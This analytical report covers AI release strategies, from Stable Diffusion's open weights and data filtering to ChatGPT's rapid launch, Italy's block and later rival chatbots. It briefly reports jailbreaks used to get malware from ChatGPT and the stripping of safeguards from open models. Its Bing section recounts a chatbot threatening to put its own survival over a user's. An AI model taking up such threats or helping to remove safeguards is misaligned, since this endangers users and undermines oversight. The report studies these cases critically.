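Stability AI's later models help separate the effect of open release from the effect of training data, because the company published the weights of all of them but changed the data. The original data came from LAION-5B, a public collection of links to web images, including pornography and some child abuse material. For version 2.0, in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images. A model trained on both pornography and pictures of children can combine them, and Mostaque told users that the company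 had to prevent one or the other because allowing both was a recipe for disaster (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*).

Kamachee and colleagues compared the versions on Civitai, a website where people share image models and pictures. They searched for sexual images and counted the adapted models with a sexual tag.

| Version | Adult images in training data | Search hits for sexual images | Sexual models | Sexual models per other model |
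|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x (August–October 2022) | Yes | More than 179,000 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| 2.x (from November 2022) | Filtered out | 128 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | Not disclosed, probably yes | More than 300,000 | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Going by these numbers, filtering seems to have had a large effect, but version 2 was also generally unpopular. The ratios in the last column imply about 76,000 non-sexual models for version 1 and 930 for version 2, about an 80-fold fall. Sexual models fell about 200-fold, so much of that drop came from people abandoning version 2 altogether. Some left because of the filtering, and others may have left because version 2 was worse at imitating celebrities and named artists. Search hits for sexual images fell about 1,400-fold, which is harder to explain by unpopularity alone.

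But people who wanted sexual images could keep using version 1, so the total number of abusive images may not have fallen.

Open weights also let people undo filtering by training a model on the missing material. Most users don't need the skill to do this. As *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. How well filtering protects therefore depends on how hard it is to undo for the most capable person willing to share the result.

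Hosting a model doesn't prevent abuse if the provider's safeguards are weak. Users of xAI's Grok, for example, made sexualized images of real people in large numbers. But a host can fix its safeguards after release, while a developer that publishes a model's weights has to get the training data right beforehand.

### Open video generators

By 2025, AI could generate convincing video, and developers were again choosing whether to host their models or publish them for download. Kamachee and colleagues studied ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads in a month on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. They searched for each model's name in six Reddit communities, three of them devoted to sexual content, on Civitai, and in an archive of Civitai's models.

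Two model families, Alibaba's Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86 percent of the hits in the sexual Reddit communities and about 40 percent in the others. Wan alone made up 62 percent of the sexual models on Civitai and the archive, and 41 percent of the other models there.

These counts cover all sexual content, including lawful pictures of imaginary adults. Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's popularity for sexual content is a reasonable guide to its use for sexual fakes of real people. They know of no direct count of such fakes, partly because much of the activity is hidden and research on it raises legal and ethical problems.

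They also read the ten developers' technical reports and licenses and wrote to each developer. Only one replied, briefly. Two developers mentioned filtering sexual images out of the training data, one of them only in that reply. Five developers' licenses prohibited non-consensual sexual images. None of the ten mentioned a staged release or any test of what its model could do if someone retrained it for abuse. The developers may have done more than they reported.

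The study argues that developers who publish capable models without filtering or other safeguards contribute to foreseeable harm. This is plausible, and the three versions of Stable Diffusion support it, but the comparison of video models supports it less well. Alibaba said that it had filtered Wan's training data, yet Wan was among the models people used most for sexual content. The report on another model, Mochi 1, mentioned no safeguards, but Mochi 1 received only 0.2 percent of the hits in the sexual communities and 4.4 percent in the others. People may simply choose the model that makes the best videos. Alibaba's filtering may also have been weak, but outsiders can't check because its report describes the filtering in only one sentence.

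Against a common objection, Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are useful even while unsafe models remain available. They say small obstacles still matter, especially because many of the people who make these images are teenagers with little technical skill. They compare the problem to online piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent.

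Civitai's experience supports both sides. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, it banned models designed to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media called this a major blow to the makers of non-consensual pornography. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for almost five months. The ban made the models harder to find for a while but did not remove them from circulation.

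### Arguments for open weights

Publishing a model also has substantial benefits, one of which is that outsiders can check it. LAION had made its collection public, so within about a week of Stable Diffusion's release Willison and the writer Andy Baio could examine 12 million of the 2.3 billion images used to train it. In December 2023, another researcher found child abuse material in LAION-5B, and LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. Outsiders had no comparable way to inspect DALL-E 2's training images, so they had to rely on OpenAI's description of its filters.

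This scrutiny depended on open data more than on open weights, and it came too late for models that had already learned from the images. But some research needs the weights, such as work on removing abilities from a trained model, because an ordinary API would not let outside researchers change a model this way. Kamachee and colleagues describe one method that kept an image model from relearning sexual content for up to 2,500 steps of further training, while it could still learn from harmless pictures.

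Open weights also give users more control. The *Framework* notes that people can run a model without internet access, keep sensitive data on their own premises and adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. DALL-E 2's ban on political images covered satire as well as propaganda, and anyone who disagreed with it had to find another tool. If only a few companies offer good models, their rules determine what most people can make. Open models reduce those companies' power and make it easier for small firms to compete.

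The critics of careless releases accept much of this. Kamachee and colleagues say that open models are important for safety research and for spreading power more widely, and they don't propose a ban. They also acknowledge that a model needs much the same abilities to make consensual sexual images as to make abusive ones, so filtering prevents lawful uses too. One of these colleagues, Stella Biderman, leads research at EleutherAI, which supported Stable Diffusion's launch.

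Most of the benefits do not depend on publishing a model immediately or training it on pornography. A researcher who gets the weights two months late loses some time, and a small business may not notice the difference. The harder cases are artists who make adult work, which filtering would obstruct, and small developers, who may not be able to afford a long test period.

### Hosted testing before open weights

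A developer can combine the two approaches by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later. The *Framework*, written by the consultancy Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends this for models of intermediate risk. Its example is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to test the model in controlled conditions, then gave more people access, including through an API. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

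With this order, a developer can still change its mind after seeing how people use the model. But GLM-5.3 is only one example, and one of the companies describing it also made it, so it is not independent evidence that the method reduces harm.

Testing a hosted model also misses some of the most important risks of open weights, because users usually cannot remove the model's filter, train it on a classmate's photos or pass on an altered copy. A developer has to retrain the model for misuse, or let testers do so, to find out what happens when users can do these things. OpenAI assessed how well its open gpt-oss models resisted tampering before it released them in August 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

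Stability AI's experience in 2022 is a reason for caution about relying on testing before release. More than 10,000 people tested a hosted version before the company published the weights, and they made more images per day than DALL-E 2's users did during most of its preview. That much testing did little to prevent fake sexual images if nobody was looking for them. Even a careful test could have missed the risks from DreamBooth, which came out the month after the release.

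### What OpenAI's caution achieved

DALL-E 2 had been available to selected users for about four months when Stable Diffusion became free to download. After that, OpenAI's limits could no longer keep a determined person from making realistic fakes.

The DALL-E 2 preview may have encouraged competitors. OpenAI warned in its risk document that showing what the technology could do might motivate others to invest in it, as Vox reported at the time. Stability AI later named DALL-E 2 among its influences. However, Stable Diffusion built mainly on earlier research by its creators in Munich and at Runway, so a similar model would probably have appeared soon anyway.

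Competition may also have led OpenAI to relax its restrictions sooner. Within about five weeks of Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI began accepting photos of real faces and dropped the waiting list. The timing also fits OpenAI's explanation for both decisions, which was that its safeguards had improved. But Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, had told Vox in the spring that some colleagues were eager to release DALL-E 2 because others were catching up.

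The limits still had some effect on OpenAI's own users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 to make fake sexual images of particular people on a large scale, although researchers later got some sexual content past its filters. Somebody who would have typed a classmate's name into a website might not have bothered to install Stable Diffusion and switch off its filter. OpenAI's caution probably prevented some abuse of this kind, at least until nudify apps made such images just as easy to create, but nobody has measured how much.

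OpenAI kept several of these methods for later products. According to its *Sora 2 System Card*, it introduced the video generator Sora 2 through limited invitations, and it restricted uploads that showed realistic people.

DALL-E 2 kept growing after Stable Diffusion's release. It had more than 1.5 million users when OpenAI dropped the waiting list in September, and OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million five weeks later. These people could have used Stable Diffusion for free and with fewer rules, but many evidently preferred a website that worked immediately, and their requests still went through OpenAI's filters.

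## ChatGPT's free launch in 2022 and why its uptake surprised OpenAI

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released a chatbot called ChatGPT on its website. Anyone could open an account and use it for free, without joining a waiting list like the one that had kept most people out of DALL-E 2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it on Twitter as an early demo that still had many limitations and was "very much a research release" (reprinted in Willison, 2025).

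A million people signed up for ChatGPT within five days of its launch. By March 2023 it had tens of millions of users, according to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), which is based on interviews with four of ChatGPT's makers. All four said they had not expected this. OpenAI had prepared its servers, monitoring and legal paperwork for a much smaller product.

### The decision to launch

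OpenAI began work on ChatGPT long before it decided to launch it. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, dates the work to early 2022, when a team was looking for a better way to make language models do what users wanted. The team used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A chatbot seemed a good candidate because users' replies show whether the last answer was useful.

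The first testers were less enthusiastic than OpenAI had hoped. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that people weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI turned to specialist chatbots for professionals, found that it lacked the data to train them, and went back to the general one almost as a last resort. Forbes, quoted by Willison, adds that the specialist versions failed to catch on inside the company, and that OpenAI changed course as tools like Stable Diffusion were becoming popular.

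The Atlantic gave another reason in November 2023. It reported that staff had heard rumors that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, was developing a chatbot. OpenAI's leaders decided to get theirs out first, and staff had about two weeks to prepare it. (What Anthropic was really planning is a separate matter, since the rumor was enough to hurry OpenAI.)

Both accounts could be true. The failure of the specialist chatbots explains why OpenAI had a general one ready, and the rumor explains why it launched in November. But the accounts give different impressions of how much care went into the launch, and they come from people with different interests. Executives would rather describe a long-shot experiment than a race, while employees who talk to reporters anonymously may be the ones who wanted to slow down. Kahn also mentions a cynical explanation, that OpenAI was raising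 money at the time, though OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence.

The two weeks cover only the final preparations. John Schulman, a cofounder, told Heaven that outsiders had been testing earlier versions for a few months. He remembered their impressions as positive, and Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, said the private test had made the team confident that people might enjoy the chatbot. Brockman remembered a more negative response. The three men may have been thinking of different versions, or the testers may have liked the chatbot but found little use for it.

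Some of the staff who knew about the launch bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from the Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), and OpenAI had reportedly set aside server capacity for about that many. ChatGPT reached at least one million users in five days. Altman said in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", which fits the bets.

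### What the board knew

The board of a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who served on the board from 2021 to 2023, said in a podcast that it had not known about the launch in advance. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Altman and Brockman were also directors, so she must have meant the other board members.

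Toner repeated this in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge later dismissed Musk's claims, but the lawsuit was about OpenAI's turn toward profit and did not settle whether the board should have heard about ChatGPT.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner and her colleagues briefly fired Altman in November 2023, responded to her in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they said that ChatGPT had been a research project and that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for eight months. They were arguing that the launch had not seemed important, which does not contradict Toner's statement that nobody told the board.

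A commenter on the discussion page *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT* similarly suggested that if OpenAI expected a minor release, it may have had no reason to report it. This is a fair defense of Altman's good faith, since a board cannot review every product update, but it is a poor rule for oversight. A board that hears only about launches that managers expect to be big will miss the ones they underestimate. Informing the directors would have taken one email. Nothing suggests they would have stopped the launch, but they might have asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

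### Why the forecast was wrong

ChatGPT was a modest technical advance. OpenAI made it by training a GPT-3.5 model further on conversations, using much the same method as for an earlier model, InstructGPT. Jan Leike, who led the team working to make models follow users' intentions, told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. Taylor and Summers give eight months, which matches a post quoted in the forum discussion that dates the base model's release to March 2022. Leike may have been counting from InstructGPT's release in January.

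Schulman said that standard tests showed no substantial difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and its predecessors. ChatGPT differed from them in how people accessed it and what it was like to use.

| | GPT-3.5 through the API | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Software developers | Anyone |
| Price | By the amount of text, after some free credit | Free |
| Way in | An account, then code or a test page | An account, then a chat box |
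| Training for conversation | Little | Dialogue data, follow-up questions, refusals |
| Fixing a poor answer | Rewrite the request | Reply in the same conversation |

The chat format and the extra training probably did more than the price to attract people at first. OpenAI had dropped the API's waiting list in November 2021, and new accounts came with a little free credit and a web page for testing requests. Somebody curious about GPT-3.5 could therefore have tried it for free in the spring of 2022, but the general public mostly ignored it. Earlier models often continued a piece of text when the user wanted an answer, so beginners had to learn how to phrase their requests. With ChatGPT, a beginner could word a question badly and then explain what they meant.

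Being free probably mattered more for what people did next. They could use ChatGPT for trivial things, come back every day and send the link to friends, who didn't need to enter a card number either. A waiting list would have interrupted this, and DALL-E 2 had grown much faster once OpenAI dropped its list. But OpenAI made all these changes to ChatGPT at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Leike said months later that the team still didn't know what was driving ChatGPT's popularity.

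OpenAI's staff were badly placed to predict ChatGPT's uptake, and they had sensible reasons to expect a small audience. They had worked with similar models for years, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders. Brockman told Forbes that none of them had found the chatbot especially useful. Fedus knew that many companies had already tried to make a general-purpose chatbot, and thought this one was unlikely to succeed.

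The way people found ChatGPT made prediction harder still. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of conversations. If an announcement brings in *S* people, and each new user attracts *k* others on average, the total is

**S + Sk + Sk² + … = S / (1 − k)**

as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* at 0.5, the total is twice the starting number, and with *k* at 0.95 it is twenty times. A forecaster who guesses 0.5 when the truth is 0.95 is therefore wrong by a factor of ten, about the size of the error in the bets. At 1 or above, growth continues until the supply of interested people starts to run out. A private test gives little idea of *k*, because the testers cannot let their friends in.

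Free access also depended on someone other than the users paying for it. Altman said that each chat cost OpenAI a few cents in computing. At three cents, a million people having ten chats each would cost $300,000. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI expected to lose $544.5 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion more, and on February 1 OpenAI introduced a paid version, ChatGPT Plus, while keeping the free one. OpenAI later told an Italian court that it had introduced the paid version because of the chatbot's unexpected popularity (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

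### Meta's Galactica

Two weeks before ChatGPT's launch, Meta released a free online demo of its own language model, Galactica. Meta had trained Galactica on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, and presented it as a tool that could summarize research and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon found that it invented papers, sometimes attributing them to real researchers, and wrote fluent articles about things that had never happened, such as the history of bears in space. Meta withdrew the demo within three days.

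ChatGPT also made things up, which Schulman said was its makers' biggest concern before launch. A chatbot could therefore become popular despite inventing facts, but it needed more than free access and a text box.

The difference was probably due largely to what the companies promised. Meta offered Galactica as a source of knowledge to scientists, who were best able to spot its errors and most likely to be angry about them. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for conversation, warned that its answers might be wrong, and had trained it to refuse some requests. Agarwal similarly told Heaven that a false statement matters more in a search engine than in "a playful chatbot".

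But a modest description protects people only while they use the product as described. Within a day of ChatGPT's launch, a Stanford dermatologist was asking it medical questions, and a software executive was using it to find errors in code. The dermatologist studied medical AI and could judge the answers, but many later users could not.

Galactica also shows that a demo is much easier to withdraw early. Meta closed it after three days, when few people depended on it. Switching ChatGPT off would have been just as easy technically, but within a week OpenAI would have been taking the service away from a million people. Meta had also published Galactica's weights, which stayed available after the demo closed.

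### What OpenAI tested before launch

OpenAI tested ChatGPT for safety. Leike told Heaven that staff and outside groups had tried to make it misbehave, and that trusted users had given feedback. ChatGPT gave some unwanted answers in the tests, but Agarwal said that GPT-3.5 could produce all of them too. Since GPT-3.5 was already public, the team did not think of ChatGPT as a new risk. Schulman said the standard was to be better than existing models on factual accuracy and other safety issues. In limited tests, ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe", so OpenAI released it.

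This assessment of marginal risk compares what two models can do but ignores who will use them. If a system attracts ten times as many users and nothing else changes, its safeguards must prevent 90 percent of the harm per user to keep total harm the same. With a hundred times as many users, they must prevent 99 percent, far more than a slightly safer model would prevent.

The reasoning was more defensible for the launch OpenAI expected. If 100,000 people had tried ChatGPT and most had stopped using it, a small improvement over GPT-3.5 might have been enough. OpenAI's mistake was to base its decision on that forecast without a plan for a much larger audience, such as a limit on new accounts.

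Accounts also differ on how closely safety staff were involved. The Atlantic reported that many employees who were not working on the launch, including some in safety roles, didn't realize it had happened. But Leike said that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Staff may have tested the chatbot without knowing when it would be released, and "everybody" may have been an exaggeration. Leike and Agarwal both worked on safety and clearly knew about the product, so OpenAI did not bypass its safety staff altogether, but employees who learned about the launch afterward could not have prepared for it.

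### Overloaded safeguards

OpenAI could monitor ChatGPT and close accounts from the first day, but it was slow to build tools that could do this at such a scale. The Atlantic reported that the servers and the traffic-monitoring tool crashed repeatedly. Even when the tool worked, staff struggled to see in detail what users were doing.

OpenAI's safety teams wanted to slow down, while its product teams wanted to build on ChatGPT's momentum. The safety teams improved how the chatbot refused abusive requests, but struggled to build a system to ban repeat abusers automatically. Without one, staff had to find repeat abusers by hand, which gave those users time to make more attempts before losing access.

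This problem came mainly from the speed of uptake. Any new service needs time to develop its enforcement, but a company that admits 10,000 people a week can see what kinds of abuse occur and stop admitting more until it can deal with them. OpenAI's later practice shows that enforcement was possible. Rules it published for 2024 provide for closing the accounts of people who repeatedly upload prohibited material. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI describes banning a user, probably linked to a Chinese government entity, who had asked for help with a proposal to track the travel of Uyghurs. These examples don't show how often OpenAI missed similar users in early 2023.

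### Cheating, false answers and malware

One can judge what the speed of the launch added to other harms by comparing the launch with a slower one that reached the same people over a year or two.

Kahn reports that students were using ChatGPT for homework within 24 hours of its launch. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks and devices in January 2023, then dropped the block a few months later. Any cheap, capable chatbot would have led to this kind of cheating. A waiting list would still have let students in, and other companies were working on similar products. But the sudden launch in the last weeks of a term left teachers no time to change their assignments. A slower release would have spread out the disruption and let some schools learn from others. Nobody knows how much learning students lost in the meantime.

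ChatGPT's false answers caused trouble on a large scale almost at once. On December 5, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written with ChatGPT. Its moderators said people were posting thousands of these answers, and too many were wrong but looked right at first glance. GPT-3.5 could have written the same answers months earlier, but they came in such numbers because many people discovered an easy way to produce them in the same week. Uptake was therefore a large part of the harm. Most of the people posting probably meant no harm, but the site's volunteers had to deal with the answers.

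People also looked for jailbreaks and shared the ones that worked. Heaven mentions users who got ChatGPT to write songs praising criminal priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums, some with little programming experience, were showing off malware they had made with ChatGPT.

The songs were mostly an embarrassment for OpenAI. The malware was more worrying, but the forum posts do not show how many victims it had or whether it worked better than programs criminals could already buy. Someone with API access could also have made the malware earlier, with fewer refusals. ChatGPT's most likely effect was to attract people who would not have bothered with the API and to spread jailbreaks faster among them. A slower release would have delayed some of this but not prevented it for long.

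### The data leak of March 2023

On March 20, 2023, some people who opened ChatGPT saw the titles of other users' conversations. The leak also exposed the names, email addresses and some payment details of ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including the last four digits and expiry date of their cards. *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, a decision by Italy's data protection authority (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali), reports that OpenAI contacted everyone who might have been affected, including 440 people in Italy.

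The cause was a previously unknown bug in open-source software, and OpenAI fixed it the same day. OpenAI said a change to its servers had caused many requests to be canceled partway through. If a request was canceled at the wrong moment, its data could stay in a shared connection and go to the next user of that connection.

A small service using the same software could have had the same bug, but ChatGPT's growth made the damage worse because more people were sharing the servers. Growth had also led OpenAI to start charging for a subscription less than seven weeks earlier, and without subscriptions there would have been no card details to expose. The known consequences were fairly small. The decision describes exposed data but no fraud, and the leaked digits would not have been enough to make a payment.

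The leak's main effect was to bring in Italy's data protection authority, the Garante. OpenAI told Ireland's data protection authority about the leak on March 23 and assumed that the Irish would inform their Italian colleagues. OpenAI had no European office then, and it founded its Irish subsidiary the next day. The Garante learned about the leak from the press.

### Italy's block

On March 30, the Garante ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. Besides the leak, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people that it used their data and had not identified a legal basis for training its models on it. It also objected that ChatGPT produced false statements about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

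Most of these problems existed before the launch. OpenAI had collected personal data from the web to train its models, and would have needed a legal basis however many users ChatGPT had. False statements about people also came from the model. The lack of an age check was more closely related to the form of release, since children are much more likely to use a free chat website than an API for programmers. The speed of uptake mostly determined how many people these failings affected before anyone corrected them.

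In its defense, OpenAI told the Garante that it had released ChatGPT as a free research preview and had neither planned nor foreseen a major consumer service. It argued that European data protection law began to apply only once people in the European Union had discovered ChatGPT and started using it. OpenAI and its lawyers began documenting a legal basis on January 11, 2023, and finished a first draft on February 24, twelve weeks after the launch.

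The Garante answered that a company must identify its legal basis before it starts to use the data. OpenAI had opened the site to almost anyone, with no limit on the number of users. Its position would be somewhat persuasive for a real experiment by a small research group, which can hardly prepare for every country its visitors might come from. Letting companies postpone their duties because they expected few users would also give the most time to those with the worst forecasts.

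On April 11 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if OpenAI explained how it used personal data, let people object to this use, offered ways to correct or delete false information, and asked users' ages. On April 28 OpenAI reported that it had met these conditions, and Italians regained access after about four weeks without it. Some changes, such as a form for objecting to data use, applied to users across Europe.

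The age check was weak at first, because users only had to state a date of birth or confirm their age. In September, OpenAI chose an outside company to verify ages in Italy, using methods that included estimating age from a selfie. The Garante also objected to OpenAI's public information campaign. OpenAI had started the campaign without the required agreement, and it consisted mainly of newspaper notices, an interview and a web page.

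The episode shows that hosted access gives governments, as well as providers, some control. Italy could have a chatbot switched off within its borders and then negotiate its return, which would have been impossible with a downloaded model. The episode also suggests that several safeguards were not very hard or slow to add. OpenAI made most of the changes within a month of the order, so it could probably have made them before the launch if it had expected so many users.

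In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under European rules, one national authority leads cross-border cases, usually the one in the country where the company has its main European office. Ireland's authority had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's authority at that point, even for conduct that had ended earlier.

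The alleged violations therefore remain undecided. The law firm ADVANT Nctm presumes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the Irish authority will now deal with them. But the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, that Ireland may have no power over what OpenAI did before it had an office there. In that case, nobody could rule on the launch period. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court.

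According to a Cross-Border Data Forum commentary, the underlying findings are difficult to contest, but the fine may have been disproportionate. If the findings are right, OpenAI launched without meeting some basic legal duties, and more than three years later the only penalty in Italy that had stood was four weeks without Italian users. The annulment gives other companies little reason to complete the required legal paperwork before a launch.

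### Benefits of the launch

Supporters of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing models early and learning from their use, can point to several ways OpenAI and the public benefited.

Users found faults in ChatGPT after its release. OpenAI collected the worst examples, discussed how to fix them, and added successful jailbreaks to the data it used for training and testing. Leike said that it is very hard to foresee everything that happens when a system reaches the real world. Schulman, for example, admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics and care about them. He thought that OpenAI could have chosen its training data better if it had known.

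However, OpenAI already knew about much of what users found. Agarwal said the team had not completely missed the jailbreaks, and that the chatbot's popularity had made known issues "bubble up and become critical". The launch may have done as much to make OpenAI work on old problems as to reveal new ones. That is still useful, but managers could have prioritized the old problems without exposing millions of people to them.

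Finding faults also takes fewer users than ChatGPT had. If a fault appears in one conversation out of *N*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

**1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ**

If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, a test in which 1,000 people have ten conversations each has about a 10 percent chance of exposing it. With 30,000 people, the chance is 95 percent. Adding more users after that mainly helps find even rarer faults. This is a reason to release a product to many more people than a small group of testers, but not to everyone in the first week. A release limited to the number of users OpenAI's staff expected would have exposed most of the same technical faults, provided that somebody noticed and reported them.

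Some effects of a chatbot appear only when many people in the same community use it. A test with 30,000 people spread around the world would not have shown what happens when half a class hands in essays by the same chatbot, or when thousands of people post its answers on one website. If society had to learn about these effects from experience, some people had to encounter them first, but a single university or city could have provided much of that experience.

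ChatGPT also showed the public what language models could do. GPT-3 had been available since 2020, but few people outside the technology industry had paid it much attention. After November 2022, teachers, lawyers and politicians could try such a system themselves instead of relying on descriptions by companies or critics. This probably made later debates about AI better informed, and it gave people some practice in doubting fluent text. But ChatGPT also impressed investors and rivals, who rushed to release their own products, and this faster development took away some of the time society had gained by learning early.

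The most direct benefit was that people found ChatGPT useful. On the first day they used it to debug programs, write recipes and draft scripts, and many kept coming back. Popularity is an imperfect measure of benefit, since people can value a product that misleads them, and some vulnerable users later came to serious harm. With a slower launch, most users would still have received the benefits some months later, perhaps from another company.

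OpenAI could have limited new accounts in the first weeks to the number its staff could monitor, raised the limit as its safeguards improved, and still reached a very large audience in 2023. The argument for such a limit is that it would have withheld little overall, although the delay would have been a real loss for someone who needed help in those months.

ChatGPT had 800 million monthly users by November 2025, according to Willison. It passed one billion in July 2026 (Pulcini, 2026, *ChatGPT di OpenAI raggiunge 1 miliardo di utenti, prezzi tagliati*), seven months later than planned.

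## How Microsoft, Google and Anthropic changed their releases after ChatGPT

A launch can cause harm through the decisions of people who never use the product. If a chatbot's popularity leads a rival company to release its own chatbot too early, and that chatbot then hurts somebody, the first launch is part of the cause.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, at least three other companies had chatbots that they had not opened to the general public. Anthropic was using one for research, Google had let small groups try one, and Microsoft was testing one in India. By the end of March 2023 all three had released a chatbot, though at first only to people on a waiting list or businesses that asked for access.

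### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic announced Claude on March 14, 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Businesses had to request access, and Anthropic opened a public chat website in July.

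Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the company delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was and did not want to start a race. In a later interview, in The Singju Post's *The AI Tsunami Is Here* (2026), he attributed the delay mainly to fear of an arms race. He thought the world "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

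By Amodei's figures, Claude could have come out in mid-September 2022, six months before its actual release on March 14, 2023 and about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Only those eleven weeks of the delay could have postponed a race, because the rest came after ChatGPT's launch.

Even that assumes an early Claude would have caused the same sensation, which is far from certain. OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT. When Character.AI, a startup founded by two former Google engineers, opened a public chatbot website in September 2022, the large companies did not rush to respond.

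Some readers doubted that Anthropic's plan would restrain it for long. The company argued that it needed the most advanced models for its safety research, while admitting that this research must not speed up the release of dangerous technology. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, objected that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all face pressure to accelerate. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* took the remark about a smaller gap to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead of anything the public could use. If so, releasing it would still have pushed competitors forward, though less than a 2022 release would have. GPT-4 turned out to be the stronger model, so Claude's launch probably added little pressure.

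### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, announced a chatbot for its search engine Bing on February 7, 2023, five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. The chatbot ran on an early version of that model. More than a million people joined the waiting list within two days, and Microsoft let them in gradually.

Microsoft had been working on a search chatbot long before ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023), ChatGPT's popularity supported the company's plan to test the software with more people. ChatGPT therefore probably affected the size and timing of the chatbot's launch more than the decision to build it.

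Within days, testers were posting strange and hostile replies from the chatbot. AFP's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023) describes it insisting that the year was 2022 and telling a person who disagreed that they had "not been a good user". It also gave advice on hacking a Facebook account. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it declared its love for him and told him he was not happily married. HotHardware's *Microsoft Sydney AI Chatbot Offers Alarming, Dark Reply* recounts that the chatbot also wrote of wanting to steal nuclear codes. It told a student in Munich who had published its hidden instructions that it would probably choose its own survival over his.

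The chatbot could not carry out its threats, and the known harm was mostly distress for users and embarrassment for Microsoft. But a similar reply could have done more damage to a lonely or suicidal person than to a journalist testing the system.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the problem to conversations of 15 or more questions. Long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied a user's tone. Microsoft also had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for "social entertainment". Two days after the post, Microsoft limited the number of questions a user could ask in one conversation.

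| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Who could use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | No announced limit | No announced limit | People admitted from a waiting list |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Same |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Same |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Same |
| May 4 | Higher than in March | Higher than in March | Anyone, with no waiting list |

The limits later rose to 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

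Limiting conversations to five turns was a crude but quick fix, because Microsoft did not need to retrain the model or understand exactly why it had gone wrong, and the change reached every user at once. But people also lost useful long conversations, and many asked for them back.

### Whether the preview worked

Microsoft said in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate conversations, and that it was running a public preview to find them. This is partly convincing, because employees checking whether a search tool works have little reason to spend two hours asking it about feelings.

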